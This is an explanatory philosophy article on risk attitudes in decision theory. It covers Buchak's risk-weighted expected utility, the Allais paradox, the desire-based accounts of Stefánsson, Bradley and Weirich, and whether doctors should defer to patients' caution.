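# Whether attitudes to risk are part of a person's values or part of their reasoning

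## What is a risk attitude, and what turns on where it belongs?

A risk attitude is whatever makes one person more willing than another to take a gamble when they value the possible outcomes alike and agree on how probable each one is. A risk-averse person leans towards the safer option, a risk-seeking person leans towards the gamble, and a risk-neutral person judges each option by its average result. The concept comes from decision theory, the study of how people choose, and how they should choose, when they do not know what each option will lead to.

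Decision theorists traditionally explain a choice by what a person believes and what she wants. Risk attitudes don't fit easily into this scheme. Two patients can want the same things to the same degree, accept the same medical statistics, and still choose different treatments because one is more cautious. Philosophers disagree about whether her caution is another thing she wants, part of how she pursues what she wants, or a mistake in her reasoning.

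The disagreement matters outside philosophy because doctors, relatives and officials often take risks for other people. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, cites numerous studies in which doctors' own risk attitudes, rather than their patients', affected their clinical decisions. Whether such a doctor has wronged the patient depends partly on whether risk attitudes are part of a person's values or part of their reasoning.

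### Credence, utility and expected utility

A person's *credence* in something is how probable she takes it to be, as a number from 0 to 1. Someone looking at an ordinary coin will usually have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads.

*Utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome, where the outcome includes everything about her situation that matters to her. The scale has no natural zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares utility to temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, since a multiplication and an addition convert either into the other. Changing the scale doesn't affect how differences compare, for instance that a person would gain twice as much by moving from a dull job to a good one as by moving from a bad job to a dull one.

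The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_nu_n$$

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates the formula with a man choosing between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. He is sure to get the stable job, which has a utility of 4 for him. The start-up may fail (utility 1, probability 0.2), do moderately well (utility 4, probability 0.5), do very well (utility 6, probability 0.29) or succeed amazingly (utility 7, probability 0.01). Its expected utility is 0.2 + 2 + 1.74 + 0.07 = 4.01, slightly above that of the stable job. On the prevailing theory of rational choice, a person ought to take the option with the highest expected utility, so this man ought to join the start-up.

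### Two sources of caution

Most people would rather have 50 dollars than a coin flip between nothing and 100 dollars, although the flip also yields 50 on average. Economists call people with this preference risk-averse. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who share it for different reasons. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, so the second 50 is worth much less to her than the first. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second 50 as from the first, but he prefers a guaranteed 50 to a gamble that could leave him with nothing.

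Alice's case is easy for expected utility theorists to explain. Her utility rises steeply over the first 50 dollars and then flattens (economists call this diminishing marginal utility), so the sure 50 has the higher expected utility. It would be odd to say that she dislikes risk. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2017) retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson that makes the same point. A professional gambler refuses to swap his one copy of a beloved book for an even chance of no copies or three. A decision analyst concludes that he must be averse to risk. The gambler rejects this, saying that he trained himself long ago to be neutral about risk and that a second and third copy are of almost no use to him.

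Bob is harder to classify. An expected utility theorist who sees only his choice will draw the same flattening utility curve for him as for Alice, but Bob will say the curve is wrong.

The same contrast arises with years of life. The example that best isolates it comes from Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*. A patient with a life-threatening condition has a choice of two treatments, neither of which affects the quality of her life:

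- Treatment 1: she loses 2 life-years for certain.
- Treatment 2: she has a 10% chance of losing 18 life-years, and otherwise loses none.

The expected loss under Treatment 1 is 2 years. Under Treatment 2 it is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, so on average Treatment 2 leaves her about ten weeks better off.

A patient could prefer Treatment 1 for the same sort of reason as Alice. Suppose she has 20 years left and the tenth year matters less to her than the first, so that the utility of her remaining life is the square root of its length in years. Treatment 1 leaves her 18 years, which has a utility of √18 ≈ 4.24. Treatment 2 leaves her 20 years with probability 0.9 and 2 years with probability 0.1, which has an expected utility of 0.9 × √20 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 4.17. Treatment 1 therefore maximises her expected utility, which explains her preference without reference to her attitude to risk.

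Thoma rules out this explanation by stipulating that the patient judges each of her remaining years to be equally valuable. The quality-adjusted life-year, which health economists commonly use to compare treatments, rests on a similar assumption, that people value time in a given state of health in proportion to its length. A patient who still prefers Treatment 1 is in Bob's position. Thoma finds it intuitive that this choice and the risk-neutral one are both rationally permissible. If so, a rational person's credences and valuations of outcomes do not together determine what she will choose.

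### A formula with a place for caution

Several theorists have proposed rules of choice that represent Bob's kind of caution with a separate number. The version most discussed among philosophers is Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, or REU. It starts from another way of calculating the ordinary average. We begin with the value of the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that, then go up the outcomes one step at a time, adding each improvement multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. For the start-up this gives 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, the same figure as before.

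Buchak's change is to put each of those probabilities through a *risk function*, r, before multiplying. With the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the formula is:

$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big)$$

The function r takes a probability and returns a weight between 0 and 1. An impossible improvement gets no weight (r(0) = 0), a certain one gets full weight (r(1) = 1), and a more probable improvement never gets less weight than a less probable one. Within those limits, each person has her own r. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement gets less weight than its probability, and the gap is proportionally larger for less probable improvements. The man with the job offers would then value the start-up at 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10 and keep the stable job.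 With r(p) = √p, he would value the start-up at 4.88 and leave the stable job.

For the two treatments, let the utility of losing a number of years be minus that number. Treatment 1 scores −2 whatever the risk function, because nothing about it is uncertain. The worst outcome of Treatment 2 is −18, and the patient has a probability of 0.9 of doing 18 years better than that. With r(p) = p²:

$$REU(\text{Treatment 2}) = -18 + r(0.9) \times 18 = -18 + 0.81 \times 18 = -3.42$$

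Treatment 1 is clearly the better choice for this patient, who would accept a certain loss of up to 3.42 years to avoid a gamble with an average loss of 1.8 years.

Much less caution than that is enough to change the choice. Treatment 1 is preferred whenever −18 + 18 × r(0.9) is below −2, or equivalently when r(0.9) is below 16/18, about 0.889. A risk-neutral patient has r(0.9) = 0.9, so lowering the weight by little more than 0.01 changes the choice. If r(p) is p raised to a power, any power above about 1.12 is enough.

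| Risk function | r(0.9) | Weight on losing 18 years | Score of Treatment 2 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √p | 0.949 | 0.051 | −0.92 | Treatment 2 |
| p | 0.900 | 0.100 | −1.80 | Treatment 2 |
| p² | 0.810 | 0.190 | −3.42 | Treatment 1 |
| p³ | 0.729 | 0.271 | −4.88 | Treatment 1 |

The third column shows the *decision weight* of the bad outcome, which is the weight it receives in the choice. The good outcome gets 0.81, so the bad one gets the remaining 0.19, and 0.19 × −18 = −3.42. But the patient's credence in the bad outcome is 0.10, so she would say that ten out of a hundred such patients will lose the 18 years.

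The weight also depends on how an outcome ranks among the others. If we offer the same patient a 10% chance of gaining 18 years, with no change otherwise, the gain receives a weight of r(0.1) = 0.01. So a 10% chance of the worst outcome has a weight of 0.19, while a 10% chance of the best has a weight of 0.01. No single credence could equal both weights, but a habit of misweighing probabilities could produce them.

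The way utility is measured causes a good deal of misunderstanding here. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form in 1944, measured utility by means of gambles. As Stefánsson and Bradley explain the method, if a person is indifferent between getting B for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C, then B lies three quarters of the way up her scale from C to A. The patient with r(p) = p² is indifferent between losing 3.42 years for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 18 years. The method therefore puts the loss of 3.42 years 90% of the way up from the worst outcome to the best. By her own valuation, on which every year counts the same, it lies only 81% of the way up. Measuring utility this way includes her caution in the utilities and produces a curve like Alice's.

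Some theorists see no problem with that, because they treat utility as only a convenient summary of a person's preferences. Others think utility should measure something real, such as strength of desire, so they think the method has misdescribed her. The two-treatments example only makes sense if utility has the second sense and measures only how much the patient values the years.

### Three readings of the gap between 0.10 and 0.19

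The formula records the gap. It does not explain what the gap is, and three accounts are available.

Buchak holds what may be called the *third-component view*, that the patient's risk attitude is separate from her beliefs and desires. The patient thinks the bad outcome no more likely than the risk-neutral patient does, and both want years of life. But she has decided for herself how to pursue them when she cannot be sure of getting them all, and she puts securing a tolerable minimum ahead of keeping the chance of losing nothing. In Buchak's terms, she has her own way to "structure the potential realization" of her aims. On this view, weights of 0.19 and 0.10 both reflect permissible ways of pursuing life-years.

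Stefánsson and Bradley defend the *desire view*, on which risk attitudes are desires whose objects are chances instead of concrete goods. A person may value money in proportion to its amount and still value a half-chance of 100 dollars at less than 50 dollars, because she has an attitude to the chance itself. Similarly, the patient may value a 10% chance of losing 18 years at −3.42, even though a tenth of −18 is −1.8. Thoma also describes a related proposal by the philosopher Paul Weirich, on which a person subtracts something from an option's expected utility for its riskiness. The patient would subtract 1.62 years' worth of utility, and anything over 0.2 would be enough to make her choose Treatment 1.

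On the *quasi-epistemic view*, a risk attitude can be correct or mistaken, as a belief can. The obvious candidate for the standard of correctness is that a probability of 0.10 should count as 0.10. By that standard, the patient's 0.19 is an error, something like misjudging a distance, even if she can state the true probability when asked. Expected utility theorists who call such patients irrational are close to this view, since they suppose that there is one right way for everyone to weigh outcomes. The view also allows other standards, including one on which a certain amount of caution is correct and strict neutrality is a mistake.

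All three accounts fit the patient's choice of Treatment 1, but they differ on what other people should do on her behalf. People who choose for someone else usually defer to what that person wants, but not to that person's factual mistakes. Makins describes the medical form of this division of labour as widely accepted. Doctors have a large part in identifying and describing the possible outcomes, and patients' values determine how good or bad those outcomes are.

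A doctor must choose between the two treatments for an unconscious patient, and he knows that she would have asked for Treatment 1. If she would have done so because she cares more about the next few years than about distant ones, he has a good case for giving it to her, whatever he thinks of her priorities. But suppose she would have done so because she misread a leaflet and believes the chance of losing 18 years is 19%, when it is actually 10%. By her figures, Treatment 2 would shorten her life by 3.42 years on average. A doctor who wants for her what she wants for herself will use the correct figure and give her Treatment 2.

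Now suppose that she read the leaflet correctly, values all years equally, and gives the bad outcome a weight of 0.19 because she is cautious. Her arithmetic is identical to that of the patient who misread the leaflet. If the desire view is right, the doctor should nonetheless treat her caution as he would treat her other wishes, because she wants something that Treatment 2 would deny her. If the quasi-epistemic view is right, her caution resembles the misreading, and the doctor has at least some reason to *override* it, that is, to act for her on a risk attitude that is not hers and without her agreement. (Were she awake the matter would look different, since most people accept that patients may make choices for themselves that others consider unwise.)

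If the third-component view is right, the usual division of labour doesn't settle what the doctor should do, because the patient's caution is neither a wish nor a mistake. Makins mentions other features of decision-making that seem to have the same status, such as whether someone writes out lists of pros and cons or goes with their gut. Nobody expects a doctor to copy those habits when deciding for a patient. Whether the doctor has more reason to follow the patient's caution is a further question, for ethics as much as for decision theory.

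The accounts disagree about a test case from Thoma. Someone picks Treatment 2 for a patient who would have picked Treatment 1, and by luck she loses no years of life. If her caution was only a way of pursuing life-years, the choice served all her ends, because she got everything she was after, even though she would have chosen differently. If her caution was a desire about chances, the choice failed to serve one of her ends, because it exposed her for a time to a risk she didn't want, even though the result was good.

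## Are risk attitudes a third component beside beliefs and desires?

The idea that the patient's caution is a way of pursuing life-years, rather than another thing she wants, comes from an argument about how people get from ends to means. Buchak understands decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns whether a person's choices make sense as means to her ends, whatever they are. She asks what a person must settle before her ends can lead her to a choice, and thinks expected utility theorists have left out part of the answer.

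### From ends to means

A person choosing between acts has to judge how much she values each possible result and how likely each act is to produce it. Her utilities and her credences represent these two judgments.

According to Buchak, a person's judgments about how much she wants each outcome and how likely it is don't yet determine her decision. Suppose one act is sure to bring her something she wants moderately, while another may bring her something she wants very much or nothing at all. She knows the odds and how strongly she wants each thing, but she still has to decide how willing she is to give up a guarantee for a chance of something better. Two people who both simply want as much money as they can get may choose differently, because one thinks the best way to pursue that goal is to take a small chance of a very large payoff, while the other prefers a large chance of a moderate one.

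An expected utility theorist can reply that a rational person takes whatever act does best on average, so there is nothing left to decide. Buchak answers that taking the best average is itself a policy for trading guarantees against chances, and that it doesn't follow from the person's values or from the probabilities. The theorist has added it, and has chosen the same policy, r(p) = p, for everybody. On this view, the man who joins the start-up because 4.01 is more than 4 has a risk attitude, just as the man who keeps the dull job does. Buchak concludes that nobody can reason towards what he values without settling on a risk attitude, even if it is the one expected utility theorists recommend.

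This argument shows at most that everyone needs such a policy. An expected utility theorist could accept this and still hold that only one policy is correct, much as there is only one correct way to add up a column of figures. Buchak holds that people may set their own risk functions, as they may choose their own ends. Most of the dispute is about this further claim. Her main evidence is a pattern of choices that many people find reasonable but that nobody could reach by averaging the utilities of sums of money.

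### The Allais choices

Bob's preference for a sure 50 dollars is weak evidence against expected utility theory, because a flattening utility curve can always explain it. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that no utility curve can fit. In Buchak's version, a man called Maurice first chooses between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4. The last two columns show the lotteries' scores if winning nothing has a utility of 0 for him, winning one million dollars a utility of 1 and winning five million a utility of 2.

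| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| L2 | 0% | 11% | 89% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L3 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

Maurice prefers L1 to L2. Either gamble could leave him with nothing, and his chances of winning something are nearly the same in both, so he chooses the one with the bigger prize. He also prefers L4 to L3, because L4 guarantees him a million and the chance of five million in L3 doesn't make up for the possibility of getting nothing. Buchak reports that most people share both preferences.

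The expected utilities in the table favour L1 and L3, and other utilities won't help. Let nothing have a utility of 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of one million and five million. If Maurice prefers L1 to L2 because it has the higher expected utility, then 0.1u₅ is greater than 0.11u₁. If he prefers L4 to L3 for the same reason, then u₁ is greater than 0.89u₁ + 0.1u₅, and subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides leaves 0.11u₁ greater than 0.1u₅. The two results contradict each other. Nothing in this proof depends on what money means to Maurice, so it holds even for theorists who regard utility as a mere summary of preferences. (Some of them respond by putting the risk itself into the description of the outcomes.)

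A risk function fits both preferences because it allows an extra percentage point of probability to matter more at some probabilities than at others. L2 offers a chance of winning something that is one point higher than L1's (11% instead of 10%), and L4 offers one that is one point higher than L3's (100% instead of 99%). With r(p) = p², the step from 10% to 11% adds 0.0121 − 0.0100 = 0.0021 to the weight, and the step from 99% to 100% adds 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, more than nine times as much. Maurice can therefore give up the extra point in the first choice and keep it in the second.

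The utilities in the table assume that the first million is worth more to him than each later one, but the explanation doesn't depend on that assumption. With r(p) = p³, a man who values five million at exactly five times one million makes the same two choices.

Buchak also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which raises a different problem for explaining risk aversion by flattening curves. Suppose someone turns down a coin flip between losing 100 dollars and gaining 110, however rich or poor she is. If a flattening curve is the whole explanation, she must also turn down a flip between losing 1,000 dollars and gaining any sum. For a gain of 110 to be worth less than a loss of 100, the curve must bend enough that an extra dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value with every 210 dollars she adds to her wealth. These losses compound, so by the time she is 10,000 dollars richer,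 an extra dollar is worth at most about 1% of what it was, and no prize is large enough to make up for the possible loss of 1,000. But if she values every dollar equally and has r(0.5) = 0.47, she refuses the small flip and accepts the larger one once the gain reaches about 1,130 dollars.

These results show that many people's choices don't fit expected utility theory with utilities attached to sums of money, but the choices could still be irrational, since many people could be making the same mistake. Buchak argues that Maurice is rational because he has stable values, can give reasons for both choices, and is consistent in his reasoning across them. This creates a presumption in his favour, which an argument against his way of reasoning could still defeat.

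### Why caring about the whole gamble might be instrumental

Maurice's reasons concern what Buchak calls the *global properties* of a gamble: its worst case, its best case and how widely its outcomes are spread. Alice's reason for preferring a sure 50 dollars was local, because it concerned one sum and the bus ticket it would buy. Bob's reason was global, because it concerned the spread of the coin flip, which is not a property of either 0 dollars or 100 dollars alone. In expected utility theory, a 10% chance of a prize adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever else the gamble contains. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, points out that for a risk-averse person a 20% chance of a million dollars may count more than twice as much as a 10% chance. With r(p) = p² and nothing else to win, it counts four times as much.

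Buchak holds that someone can care about the worst case without having an extra end, such as safety. A person may attend to the worst case for purely instrumental reasons, because she thinks that securing something of moderate value serves her general aim better than making something of great value merely possible. The patient who picks Treatment 1 can explain her choice entirely in terms of years of life, since she wants years and Treatment 1 guarantees all but two of them.

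An expected utility theorist will object that Treatment 2 serves the patient's aim better because it yields more years on average. Neither Buchak nor the theorist has a neutral measure to settle this, since they disagree about whether the average is the right standard. Buchak's claim that the concern is instrumental is therefore one of the competing interpretations of the patient's reasoning.

One competing interpretation is that cautious people are really pessimists, who think that whatever would be bad for them is more likely to happen. Buchak's discussion of trade-offs answers it. Take a woman who values every dollar equally and has r(0.5) = 1/3, so that on a coin flip the worse result gets a weight of 2/3 and the better result 1/3. We offer her 10 dollars more if the coin lands heads in exchange for 20 dollars less if it lands tails:

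- If she currently stands to get 0 on heads and 170 on tails, she doesn't mind either way. The 10 dollars improve her worse result and the 20 come off her better one, and 2/3 × 10 equals 1/3 × 20.
- If she stands to get 100 on heads and 70 on tails, she refuses. The 20 dollars now come off her worse result, so she would lose 13.3 in weighted value and gain 3.3.

A pessimist might behave the same way because she thinks heads is less likely whenever heads would be good for her. To check whether this explains the woman's refusal, we can offer her a prize and let her choose whether to receive it on heads or on tails. If she is always indifferent, she thinks the two are equally likely, and something else explains her refusal. Buchak includes this test in her theory as an axiom, Strong Comparative Probability, which requires a person's credences to stay the same whatever she stands to win. Another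 axiom, Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency, requires her to judge trades consistently across gambles that rank the events in the same order, such as gambles where tails is always the better result. Expected utility theory requires consistency across all gambles, and the woman's refusal violates that stronger requirement.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak uses these tests to give each attitude its own role in a person's preferences. The trades a person treats as equal when the ranking of events stays the same reveal their utilities, and the events they would rather bet on reveal their credences. The amount of compensation they need elsewhere in a gamble to make up for a change in its best event reveals their risk function. Buchak therefore rejects the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to make the risk function part of the utilities, which she thinks would produce a "muddle"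 of two attitudes.

This is good evidence that preferences have three separable features, but it doesn't follow that people's minds contain three kinds of attitude. In most of that reply, Buchak stays neutral on whether the attitudes exist apart from preferences. She goes further in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, where she writes that we try to make our beliefs fit the world and the world fit our desires, but that a risk function plays neither role. On her view, it is neither a belief about how much risk one ought to tolerate nor a desire for more or less risk. Stefánsson and Bradley, who defend the desire view, agree that an attitude to risk differs from a desire for money or years of life, but they think it is still a desire.

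### How much a person may decide for herself

Buchak's limits on the risk function rule out a few preferences. Because r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, a gamble is never worth less than its worst outcome or more than its best. So a patient who maximises REU, however risk-averse, cannot prefer a certain loss of 18 years to Treatment 2, whose worst outcome is the loss of 18 years. Because r never falls as the probability rises, making a good result more likely never makes a gamble worse.

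*Risk and Tradeoffs* allows r to stay flat over some probabilities, which permits a rule called *maximin*. A person who follows maximin looks only at the worst case, so r is 0 for every probability short of certainty. She would rate a 99% chance of a million dollars no higher than no chance. In her book, Buchak requires r to rise at every point, which excludes maximin. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains how this requirement follows from the idea of reasoning from ends to means. A chance of a better result always gives a person some reason to choose an act, and only a chance of a worse result can outweigh it. Every possible improvement must therefore count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability.

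Easwaran also shows that the scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, because any other finite scale leads to the same choices, as with utility. The patient's weights of 0.81 and 0.19 could as well be 81 and 19. This makes decision weights look less like distorted probabilities, which have to add up to 1, and more like measures of how much each part of a gamble matters to her. A critic can still suspect that she is weighing badly, because the ratio of her weights is still 81 to 19, not 90 to 10.

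If weights can be infinite, a person can give the worst case infinite weight, so that improving it comes before everything else, and still count improvements elsewhere. Unlike a follower of maximin, she prefers a 99% chance of a million dollars to getting nothing for certain. If Easwaran is right, even someone who would never worsen her worst case to improve her chance of something good can be reasoning from ends to means.

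Buchak's conditions on r allow a very wide range of risk attitudes, even without infinite weights. For example, r(p) = p¹⁰⁰ meets all of them. A patient with this function gives Treatment 2 a score so close to −18 that she would accept a certain loss of about four hours less than 18 years to avoid a 10% chance of losing the full 18. Many readers will think that no sensible person could want this, but anyone who thinks it irrational needs a further principle that sets a limit on caution.

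### Risk attitudes as policies of the will

If a risk attitude is neither a belief nor a desire, it may be a kind of intention, as Murray and Buchak (2019) propose in *Risk and motivation*. They begin from a dispute about what, besides belief, determines a person's motivations. Humeans say that desires do. Rationalists say that judgments about value or reasons do. Volitionalists think that states of the will, such as intentions, also play a part.

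Murray and Buchak argue that decision theory supports the volitionalists. A person can know what she values and what reasons she has, and still not know how much risk to take. In their view, she settles this with a "self-governing policy" to weight her desires or reasons in a certain way. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks people need such policies when their values and reasons leave a choice open. Murray and Buchak argue that this is typical of everyday decisions, not limited to rare cases such as ties, because so many everyday decisions depend on how much risk to take.

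A policy of this kind resembles a resolution. Someone who resolves to finish every book she starts has decided how to act on the wants and opinions she already has. She hasn't learned anything about books, and she needn't enjoy the dull ones any more than before. She can keep the resolution, break it or give it up. The comparison makes it easier to understand how, on the third-component view, a risk attitude can belong to a person and hold steady from one choice to the next without being about anything she wants to have or thinks is true.

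The comparison fits some people better than others. An investor who has thought about losses and decided never to stake more than she can spare has a policy in the full sense. But many cautious people have never decided to be cautious. They may be timid by temperament or anxious whenever money is at stake, and some wish they were bolder. Murray and Buchak could say that anyone who regularly gives extra weight to bad outcomes has the policy, whether or not she ever adopted it. But "intention" would then mean little more than "habit", and a habit is less plausibly an expression of a person's will than a decision is.

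### From permission to deference

It is a short way from Buchak's theory to a conclusion about how to treat other people. If reasonable people can differ in their caution, it seems to follow that a doctor or relative should respect a person's caution as they respect her wishes. The inference has two steps:

1. Rationality permits different risk attitudes.
2. Whatever rationality permits deserves the deference that people give to desires.

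In practice it is easy to treat the steps as one. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023) describes a doctor who must choose a treatment for a patient and learns the patient's utilities and risk attitude from those close to them. Treatment 1 has a 1/4 chance of a result worth 10 and a 3/4 chance of one worth 7, so its expected utility is 7.75. Treatment 2 has a 1/4 chance of a result worth 2 and a 3/4 chance of one worth 10, so its expected utility is 8. A risk-neutral patient would pick Treatment 2. A risk-averse patient with r(p) = p² would pick Treatment 1, which scores 7.19 against 6.5. Asking how cautious the patient is seems as natural as asking what the patient values, and few readers will notice that it needs its own justification.

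Buchak's arguments about means and ends, the Allais choices and the axioms all support step 1. They concern what a person may rationally choose for herself. They don't cover choices that someone else makes for her, so a reader could accept all of them and still think that a doctor should choose by the average.

Step 2 is also not true in general. Buchak says that rationality doesn't require a single risk function, just as it doesn't require a single utility function or a single credence function. Two people with different starting assumptions can look at the same small trial of a new drug, and one can reasonably be more hopeful than the other. If the more hopeful one falls ill, her doctor doesn't have to adopt her hopes when he chooses her treatment. He will use his own best estimate, even though hers was permissible. So rationality permits some attitudes that nobody thinks the doctor must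 defer to.

People defer to someone's desires because getting what she wants tends to be good for her, or because her life is hers to direct. If Buchak is right that a risk attitude isn't a desire, these reasons don't automatically apply to it. Comparing risk attitudes to resolutions doesn't settle whether others should defer to them, because only some resolutions call for deference, and we would still need to know which kind a risk attitude resembles. A brother who looks after his sister's affairs while she is ill has some reason not to borrow in her name if she has resolved never to borrow money, but he may use a computer even if she has resolved to do her accounts by hand.

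Makins argues that doctors should defer to patients' risk attitudes. *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, published in Philosophy and Medicine, explains that his argument relies on the idea that risk attitudes reflect patients' values or desires about their options. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory can't simply borrow this argument and has to find another reason for deference.

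The inference also fails in reverse. Even if step 1 is false and the cautious patient is irrational, it doesn't follow that her doctor may ignore her caution, because people often defer to wishes they think foolish. Most families would bury a man with his golf clubs if he asked them to, even if he couldn't explain what purpose it would serve.

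## Are risk attitudes desires about chances and risk?

If a patient's caution were itself a wish, a doctor would have the same reason to respect it as to respect her other wishes. Buchak denies that caution is a wish. Stefánsson and Bradley accept her description of desires, as attitudes that we try to make the world fit, but use it to argue that attitudes to risk are desires. Bob would rather have 5 dollars than a gamble worth 5 dollars on average. He turns down bets and hedges the ones he already has, which looks very much like trying to make the world fit an attitude. They argue that if his risk function represents how he structures the pursuit of his aims, then he wants his gambles to have that structure.

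This shows that Bob has preferences about gambles, and Buchak can accept that. A man who wants to visit Rome also wants a train ticket, but only as a means of getting there. Bob may likewise want safe gambles only as a means to something else. The desire view needs the stronger claim that people like or dislike chances for their own sake.

### The value of a chance

Stefánsson and Bradley start from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which desires are attitudes to propositions, meaning anything that might be true. They add propositions about chances, which are objective probabilities such as the failure rate of a treatment. A patient can then have one attitude to losing 18 years of life and another to a 10% chance of losing them. Orthodox theory requires the value of the chance to be a tenth of the value of the loss. Stefánsson and Bradley drop this requirement and treat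 a person's risk attitude as the relation between the two values.

For the cautious patient choosing between the two treatments, who values all years equally and has r(p) = p², the values would be these:

| Chance of losing 18 years | Value in proportion to the chance | Value to the cautious patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.8 | −3.42 |
| 50% | −9 | −13.5 |
| 90% | −16.2 | −17.82 |
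| 100% | −18 | −18 |

Eliminating a 10% risk is worth 3.42 years to her, while reducing a certain loss to a 90% chance of it is worth only 0.18 years. The same pattern explains the Allais choices. Buchak's formula gave Treatment 2 the same score of −3.42, so we can't tell from the patient's choice whether she is weighting the loss of years or valuing the chance of it.

The theories differ more clearly over people who are bold about some things and timid about others. Buchak's formula gives each person one risk function. On Stefánsson and Bradley's account, there is no reason to expect a person's attitudes to chances of money to match their attitudes to chances of health. For example, a professional gambler may play for the highest average winnings in the casino but be extremely careful about his health.

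Suppose the patient has taken Treatment 2 and knows that she has lost nothing. She might still care that she faced a 10% chance of disaster. Someone who never cares what the chances were once she knows the outcome is *chance-neutral*. Stefánsson and Bradley proved in earlier work that valuing gambles at their average amounts to being chance-neutral. Their account therefore implies, surprisingly, that if the patient's desires explain her preference for Treatment 1, she must care about some chances even when she knows the outcome.

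Stefánsson and Bradley see nothing irrational in caring about past chances. In their view, decision theory asks only that a person's values be consistent with each other, and a rule against caring about past chances would tell her what to value. That seems right, but many cautious people would say that a risk no longer matters to them once it is over. Buchak can accept what such a person says, because on her theory the risk affected only the choice. Stefánsson and Bradley have to say that the person has misdescribed her desires, or that her caution doesn't fit those desires.

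### Two coins

Stefánsson and Bradley use an example with two coins to give a separate argument for their theory. One coin is known to be fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, but the bettor isn't told which. A bet on either coin pays 10 dollars for heads. Most people think heads is equally likely on both coins, yet in experiments on choices like this they tend to prefer the bet with known chances. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. Buchak's formula gives the two bets the same score because the prizes and the credences are the same.

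If people value chances, the bets differ. A bet on the fair coin is certain to give a half-chance of the prize. A bet on the strange coin gives either the whole prize or no chance of it, and a person who thinks these outcomes equally likely will value the bet halfway between them. She will prefer the fair coin if a half-chance is worth more than half as much to her as the whole prize, which happens when each extra bit of chance is worth less than the one before.

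This is an advantage for anyone who thinks ambiguity aversion is reasonable, though Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge that some people don't. But it fits badly with the cautious people who motivated the theory. Someone who values every dollar equally and still refuses fair gambles must value a half-chance of the prize at less than half the prize's value. If r(p) = p², she values it at a quarter, so she ought to prefer the strange coin, which is worth half to her.

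Stefánsson and Bradley reconcile caution with ambiguity aversion by supposing that extra money and extra chance both add less value the more a person already has, though at different rates. A half-chance of 100 dollars is then worth more than half as much as 100 dollars, and people refuse the gamble only because a sure 50 dollars is worth even more. Their caution comes from the diminishing value of extra money, as in Alice's case, while their attitude to chances makes them more willing to gamble. This may be true of many people, but it isn't true of Bob.

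### Disliking the riskiness of an act

Weirich's version of the desire view uses a *mean-risk principle* instead of a special curve for chances. In *Evaluation of an Act*, this principle equates an act's utility with the sum of its expected utility ignoring risk and the intrinsic utility of the risk itself. Weirich justifies the addition by arguing that a person can evaluate an act's risk and its prospects independently. According to Thoma, Weirich allows people to be more or less averse to risk but not to seek it. A climber who wants the danger as well as the summit would then count as irrational on his theory but could be rational on Stefánsson and Bradley's.

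A penalty for risk can produce strange choices unless something limits it. Suppose a patient dislikes spread in an act's possible results. By the usual measure of spread, the variance, a 10% chance of losing 18 years is as risky as a 90% chance. If she subtracts 2 years' worth of utility for that amount of spread, she prefers Treatment 1 to Treatment 2, as many people might. But she then values a 90% chance of losing 18 years at −16.2 − 2 = −18.2, so she would rather lose the 18 years for certain, even though the gamble can't turn out worse and she might lose nothing.

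Buchak's rule excludes that preference. A defender of the desire view can choose a different measure of riskiness, or accept that someone who hated suspense enough might reasonably have the preference. Neither answer is very satisfying. The desire view treats dislike of risk as one desire among others, and it is hard to say why there should be a limit on how strong that desire can be.

Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen show in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects* that Stefánsson and Bradley's theory also allows a separation like Weirich's. If a gamble L has possible outcomes A₁ to Aₙ with chances x₁ to xₙ, and we set the value of the status quo at zero, its value is:

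$$V(L) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,V(A_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,V(L \mid A_i)$$

The sum on the left is the gamble's instrumental value, which comes from its possible outcomes. The sum on the right is its intrinsic value, which comes from how it distributes the chances. V(L | Aᵢ) is the value to a person of having faced the gamble, given that outcome Aᵢ occurred. Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen give the example of Ruth, who values winning against the odds. Having faced long odds makes a win more valuable to her, but it needn't add any value to a loss.

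They also find that Jeffrey's theory requires the intrinsic values of all the gambles a person might face to average to zero, when each is weighted by her credence that she will face it. The value of losing 18 years is already an average over the ways she might lose them, so the risk in one gamble can only count as better or worse than the risk she expected. To keep the numbers simple, we can assume our patient was almost sure she would face no such gamble.

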